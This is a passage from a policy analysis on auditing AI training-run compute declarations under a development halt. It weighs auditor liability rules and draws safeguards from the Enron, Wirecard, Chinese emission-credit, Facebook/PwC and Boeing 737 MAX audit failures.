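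| Compulsory insurance | Make sure that money is available for claims | Insurers may refuse cover or exclude the main risks |
| Statutory duty to the public | Let people sue without a contract | They still have to prove that the audit caused their loss |
| Safe harbour | Protect auditors who follow professional standards | Auditors may do only what is on the list |

Some countries **cap** auditors' liability for company audits. Germany limits liability for ordinary carelessness in the audit of a listed company to €16 million, but sets no limit for gross negligence or intent. In the example above, a $20 million cap would reduce the expected cost of skipping the checks to $200,000, a fifth of the saving. The threat of losing its licence might matter more to the auditor, since that would cost it $20 million of income every year.

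**Proportionate liability** is the general rule in American federal securities cases for defendants who did not knowingly break the law. If a false declaration caused $1 billion in losses and the auditor was 10% at fault, it would pay $100 million. This seems fair to an auditor whom the developer deceived. But if the developer were insolvent, as the breast implant maker PIP was, the people harmed would bear the other 90%.

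A bond could work without a lawsuit. The auditor would forfeit it if the second team, which repeats part of the audit, found that the auditor had skipped required checks. If the authority held $5 million for each audit for ten years, a firm auditing three runs every two years would eventually have $75 million held at once. One standing bond per firm would be more practical.

**Compulsory insurance** would make a $100 million liability more realistic for a small firm. An insurer that saw a 1% chance per audit of paying the full amount would have to charge more than $1 million, which is over a quarter of the price of a $4 million audit. The EU requires medical device certifiers to carry liability insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Auditors would also need to check for exclusions covering war and acts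 of governments, which an insurer might invoke if a state had helped the developer cheat.

**A statutory duty to the public** would remove the *Ultramares* problem. Under Section 552, people with a public duty to provide information can already be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A treaty could give auditors such a duty, but the number of possible claimants would then be enormous. International nuclear liability agreements avoid this difficulty by making the plant's operator pay for an accident, whoever was at fault, and requiring it to carry insurance. Under a halt, the public could similarly claim from the developer, and the auditor would answer to the authority.

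Brundage and colleagues favour **safe harbours** for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice and no gap in liability results. There is no established practice yet for auditing training runs, so the authority would have to write the required checks first. It should withdraw the protection when an auditor ignores a warning sign, in line with the EU court's ruling on breast implants. Otherwise, an auditor who had replayed the required 1,250 steps could ignore an engineer's report of a second run without becoming liable.

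The most workable arrangement is probably to make auditors liable to the authority for a substantial, insured sum if they are careless, and without limit if they are reckless or dishonest. Auditors could earn a safe harbour by completing the required checks and reporting every warning sign. The developer would compensate the public and would have to carry its own insurance for this.

### Should a clean opinion protect the developer?

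A developer that hired experts and showed them everything has a good argument that it should not suffer for their mistake when the mistake concerns an unclear rule. Suppose the developer of the invented run followed an approved measurement plan that left out recalculated intermediate results, and the auditor confirmed 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the authority later decided that the developer should have counted those results, making the total 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be unfair to punish the developer for the difference.

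The argument that a developer relied on the auditor's opinion fails when the developer knew more than the auditor. A developer that used 30 trillion tokens and declared 20 trillion knew the true figure, so it did not rely on the opinion. If a clean opinion protected it anyway, deceiving the auditor would become the safest way to break the limit.

Emissions trading offers a compromise between fully protecting an operator whose certificate is wrong and not protecting it at all. In a 2015 case, the sugar producer Nordzucker had surrendered enough allowances to cover its verified emissions, but the authority later found that the verified figure was too low. The EU Court of Justice held that the standard penalty for missing allowances did not apply automatically, but that member states could impose other penalties. California's SB 813 takes a similar middle course.

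Under a halt, the authority should decide the developer's penalty separately from what happens to the model. A clean opinion could reduce or cancel the penalty if the developer had disclosed all the relevant records, had no reason to doubt the figures and reported the error as soon as it found it. The developer should have to prove these points, because it holds most of the evidence. But the opinion should not let the developer continue the run or keep using a model that exceeds its permit, because an honest mistake about the amount of training does not make the model any less capable.

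## Audits that failed and how

An auditor can sign a false declaration without meaning to deceive anyone. It may fear losing a client, accept forged documents, vouch for a site that nobody else can inspect, or take the managers' word. Some certifiers work for the company they are checking. Each of these weaknesses appears in one of five cases from the past 25 years, although no court has yet established what happened in the case involving emission projects in China.

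### Enron and a client worth $52 million a year

Arthur Andersen audited the Texan energy company Enron from the mid-1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had to judge whether the accounts gave a fair picture of Enron's finances, which depended heavily on how Enron treated several partnerships run by its chief financial officer and one of his staff. Enron could leave a partnership's debts out of its accounts only if outsiders had provided at least 3% of the capital and stood to lose it. At one partnership, Chewco, Enron had secretly protected part of the outsiders' money, so Chewco's debts belonged in Enron's accounts. In November 2001, Enron corrected its treatment of Chewco and other partnerships, which removed almost $600 million of the profits it had reported since 1997.

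When Andersen audited Enron, it was checking accounting on which it had also advised. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of partnerships, on top of its normal audit fee. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld information about Chewco, but the firm already knew a great deal about the partnerships.

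In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that Congress later released, they talked about the chief financial officer's conflicts of interest, thought fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep Enron. Weeks later, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, off Enron matters. He had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Enron had complained about him.

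The public warnings came from journalists and from investors betting against Enron's shares. Inside the company, an accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman in August 2001. The Powers committee concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already given up auditing.

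Even if a regulator had assigned Andersen to Enron, the firm's advisory work would have compromised the audit. An auditor of training runs should therefore not help design the developer's measurement plan or record-keeping. The treatment of Bass suggests that the developer should also have no say in who reviews the file, and that the auditor should report unresolved disagreements within its team to the permitting authority.

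### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that about €1.9 billion in trust accounts abroad was "highly unlikely" to exist (Degen, 2026). It filed for insolvency a few days later. Recent reports from the criminal trial put the missing amount at €1.7 billion. EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for years and refused only those for 2019.

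Confirming a bank balance is one of the simplest tasks in an audit, because the auditor can ask the bank. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had for several years failed to ask a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee in charge of the accounts. *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the judges in Munich have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances. One defendant, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has called the company's figures "synthetic fictions".

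In March 2017, EY told Wirecard's finance chief that the company had not properly documented some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016, according to FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren*. At the end of that month, EY threatened to qualify its audit opinion, but a few days later it issued an unqualified one. Wirecard's insolvency administrator wants to know why, and in December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely granted his demand to see EY's files, heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports. He ultimately wants €1.5 billion from EY.

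An employee in Wirecard's Singapore legal department noticed the first signs of fraud. His documents reached the Financial Times, which began publishing them in January 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard then hired KPMG to refute the allegations, but KPMG could not confirm that the money Wirecard claimed to have existed. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing Wirecard's money in their accounts were false.

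In 2023, the German audit regulator barred EY from taking on new listed clients for two years over its 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard, and fined the firm and five current or former employees up to €500,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The regulator did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The ban lasted until March 2026, but EY's German revenue grew by 2.3% to about €2.7 billion in the 2024/25 financial year, dpa-AFX's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* reports. A €500,000 fine is about 0.02% of that revenue. The insurer Allianz has since decided to propose EY as its auditor for 2027.

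Investors have had little success in court. In November 2025, American shareholders dropped a lawsuit that included claims against EY's German firm, after telling the court there was no money to recover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025). In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice kept EY out of the German investors' test case. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reports the lower court's reasoning that such cases cover false information to the market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY individually. But in Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), lawyers for the lead claimant acknowledge that the court considers EY liable only for intentional and immoral harm. They believe they can prove such harm and expect to finish the cases in 2027.

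In the criminal trial, the former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies knowing about the fraud. The judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to awp's *Wirecard* (2026).

For a training run, a cloud invoice or a chip delivery record would serve the same purpose as the bank balance. When requesting one from the company that issued it, the auditor should use contact details that the developer did not supply. The events of 2017 also show why an auditor should notify the permitting authority as soon as it considers a qualified opinion. If the auditor later changed its mind, it would have to explain what new evidence had persuaded it.

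### Emission projects in China

German fuel suppliers must reduce the greenhouse gas emissions of the fuels they sell. For several years, they could meet part of this requirement with credits from projects that cut emissions at oil and gas fields abroad, for example by capturing gas that the operators would otherwise have burned off. The German Environment Agency approved the projects and issued the credits. The project operators hired accredited private firms to check the plans beforehand and confirm the reductions afterwards.

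Many of the projects were in China. In 2023, an informant told the agency that some of them might be fraudulent, and German biofuel producers began to investigate too. They had a commercial interest, since cheap credits reduced demand for their fuel. Satellite images suggested that some of the supposedly new installations had existed before the projects began. The German broadcaster ZDF reported that there was an abandoned chicken farm at the location given for another project. By the summer of 2024, the agency had doubts about around 40 projects.

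The verifiers had certified work that the agency could not easily check, because German officials need the Chinese government's consent to inspect a site in China. Berlin prosecutors searched several premises in July 2024 and announced they were investigating 17 managers and employees of verification firms on suspicion of fraud. No conviction is known, so it is unclear whether the verifiers took part in a fraud, were deceived by the operators or did careless work. The government closed the scheme to new projects in 2024.

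A fictitious project earned credits for a reduction that never happened. The equivalent under a halt would be a developer declaring a run that never takes place and using the permitted chips to train a different model. The chips, electricity and invoices would match the declaration, so the auditor would have to rely on replaying steps during the run. The second team would also need to be able to enter the data centre without notice, and the host government should consent to such visits before the authority issues a permit.

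### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and the company hired PwC as the assessor.

PwC had to judge whether Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. It started with a written statement in which Facebook's management described the controls and asserted that they were effective, and then tested those controls. This is a normal way to do an attestation, but it lets the client decide much of what the assessor examines.

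PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found Facebook's privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users from the developer of a personality quiz. Most of those users had never used the quiz. The heavily redacted public version of the assessment does not mention this. The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data, but most users learned of it only in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, spoke to the press.

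The New York Times reported in 2018 that PwC, in a 2013 assessment, had found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked how two makers of mobile devices and software handled its users' data. PwC still gave a favourable overall opinion, and the public version of its report omitted the finding. The FTC had the full report but is not known to have acted on the finding at the time.

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 and accepted a stricter order. The FTC now has to approve the assessor, who must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently instead of relying primarily on management's assertions. The same rule should apply under a halt, because an auditor who tests only the controls a developer describes may never check whether some of the chips bypass them.

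### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers do much of the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees could check designs and approve some of them on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. A few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because describing it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines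 a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change and worked from a description of the weaker version. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after faulty sensor readings had triggered the software. Accident investigators, journalists and Congress then uncovered the weaknesses in the certification. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

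The House committee also published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence two years before the first crash that many of its certifiers did not feel free to do their job. An authority that supervises training run auditors could run such a survey itself every year to learn about undue pressure before anything went wrong.

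Auditors of training runs should not delegate sign-off to the developer's engineers, even though the engineers understand the cluster best. The engineers can still explain the records and operate the machines. The late change to MCAS is also relevant, because developers often change training runs after they start. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, if a developer switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on day 40, the auditor's confirmation of the compute estimate would lapse until somebody checked the new figures.

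### How often auditors find fraud

In each of the five cases, outsiders or employees raised the alarm, or investigators found the problem after a disaster. Larger collections of cases show a similar pattern. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated inside organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13% and external audits only 2%, although 83% of the defrauded organisations had external auditors.

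The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements, which are the auditors' main concern. The median loss was $104,000, too small to matter in the accounts of a large company. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss of more than $300,000.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. These cases were closer to the auditors' main task. Auditors brought only about 10% to light, compared with 17% for employees and 13% for the media, though this was five times the auditors' share in the ACFE survey.

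For a halt, these figures support protecting and rewarding staff who report undeclared runs. They do not directly predict how often an auditor would catch a false declaration. Company auditors mostly sample documents, while an auditor of training runs could replay training steps and would have a precise limit to check against. But a developer with a government's help could prepare better forgeries than most company managers.

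### Why detected cases give a biased picture

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Because detected frauds alone don't show how many stay hidden, the paper uses the fall of Arthur Andersen, when all of the firm's clients had to find new auditors at once and regulators, investors and journalists examined them with unusual care. The estimate assumes that this scrutiny exposed nearly every fraud among those companies and that they had been about as honest as others. Under those assumptions, the difference in detection rates between Andersen's former clients and other companies shows how much fraud went unnoticed elsewhere.

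This would make the auditors' record look worse. Out of 300 frauds, about 100 would become known, and auditors would have revealed ten, or about 3% of all 300. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were typical, which is open to question after Enron, although the researchers found no sign that those clients had been more prone to fraud.

Other gaps in the data make auditors look less effective than they are. If an auditor finds invented sales in February and the company removes them before it publishes its accounts in March, the public never learns about them, so the case doesn't appear in lists of corporate frauds. Those lists also omit managers who decide not to invent sales because an auditor is coming. The ACFE survey is also biased because ACFE members report cases that somebody thought worth investigating. The five cases above are even less representative, because people remember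 them for the size of the failure.

Audit statistics under a halt would have the same problem. Twenty clean opinions in a row could mean that every developer was honest or that some deceived their auditors. The planted errors and repeated checks that could determine an auditor's pay would also help here, because the authority would know how many errors the auditor should find.

### What audits do well

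The evidence that audits reduce ordinary errors is stronger. Clatworthy and Peel (2013) searched the published accounts of private British companies for basic mistakes, such as figures that did not add up, and found that unaudited accounts were about twice as likely to contain one. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) had rare access to the profits that Chinese companies had calculated before their audits. They found that the corrections auditors required made profits more persistent from one year to the next, a common measure of reliable accounts.

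Lenders also seem to value audits. Minnis (2011) found that private American companies with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than similar companies without them. The audited accounts were also a better guide to future cash flows. The companies chose whether to be audited, so some of the difference may come from better-run companies choosing audits.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In an experiment with more than 400,000 Chilean firms, Pomeranz (2015) and the country's tax authority sent some of them a letter warning of closer scrutiny. Those firms declared more value-added tax, mainly on sales to consumers, who have no reason to keep a receipt. The letters had much less effect on sales to other firms, where the buyer's records already discouraged cheating. This experiment concerned government audits, unlike the one in Gujarat, but it supports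 comparing a developer's figures with those of its cloud provider and chip supplier.

The design of the audit also matters. In the ACFE survey, organisations with ordinary external audits had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without. Organisations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those without, and their frauds lasted 8 months rather than 16. Careful organisations are probably more likely to have both kinds of audit, so these comparisons do not prove that the audits caused the differences.

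An audited training declaration would probably contain fewer mistakes than an unaudited one, even if the auditor could not detect sophisticated fraud. The authority would have a better record of how much computing power each developer used, and honest developers would have a reason to keep their logs in order.

### What auditors promise

After a scandal, auditors often say that an audit is not meant to guarantee the absence of fraud. An English court accepted a version of this argument in the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896. A manager had exaggerated the amount of cotton and yarn in the mill, and the auditors had relied on his certificates without checking the stock. The court held that they had not been negligent. One judge wrote that an auditor is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound" and may trust the company's employees unless something arouses suspicion.

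Auditors' duties have grown since then, usually after a failure. In 1938, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have recorded about $10 million of stock that did not exist. American auditors then had to start attending stock counts and asking customers to confirm their debts. The latest international standard on fraud, a revision of ISA 240, applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to be more sceptical and to say more about fraud in their reports, but their aim is still reasonable assurance.

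The expectation gap is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. Porter (1993) surveyed auditors and users of accounts in New Zealand and divided the gap into three parts. About 34% came from expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, 50% from duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the law and professional standards did not require, and 16% from auditors failing to meet existing standards. The percentages depend on which duties the survey listed, but they suggest that better rules could close much of the gap.

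The defence that a company audit has limits is convincing when a skilled forger deceives an auditor who followed sound rules. It is less convincing for Wirecard, because asking a bank to confirm a balance was already normal practice. PwC could fairly reply that the FTC's original order allowed it to rely on management's description. The defence does not help Boeing's certifiers, because they had agreed to protect the public on the FAA's behalf.

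Under a halt, a foreign government might read "free from material misstatement" in an auditor's opinion as proof that no forbidden run had taken place, which could be dangerous. The opinion should therefore state which sites and dates the audit covered, how large a diversion its tests could have missed, and whether the auditor looked for undeclared runs. A government that wanted more certainty would then know what its own inspectors or intelligence services still had to check.

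### Matching safeguards

| Case | Broken link | The same link in a training declaration | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | The auditor depended on the client's fees and had advised on the accounting | The developer hires a firm that also helped to design its compute records | The authority assigns the auditor for one fixed term and forbids it to do other work for the developer |
| Wirecard | Evidence of the cash came from the client and its trustee | Cloud invoices and delivery records pass through the developer's hands | The auditor gets them directly from the issuer, and a second team repeats some of the requests |
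| Emission projects in China | Private verifiers vouched for sites that the authority could not inspect | A declared run that never took place hides a different one | The auditor replays random steps during the run, and the host government agrees in advance to unannounced visits |
| Facebook | The assessor started from management's description of the controls | The auditor samples from the developer's list of runs | The auditor starts from the chip registry, extracts the job records itself and chooses its own tests |
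| Boeing 737 MAX | The manufacturer's employees approved its designs, and a late change escaped proper review | The developer's engineers measure the compute, or change the run after approval | The auditor makes the measurements, and its findings lapse after any important change until it has checked again |
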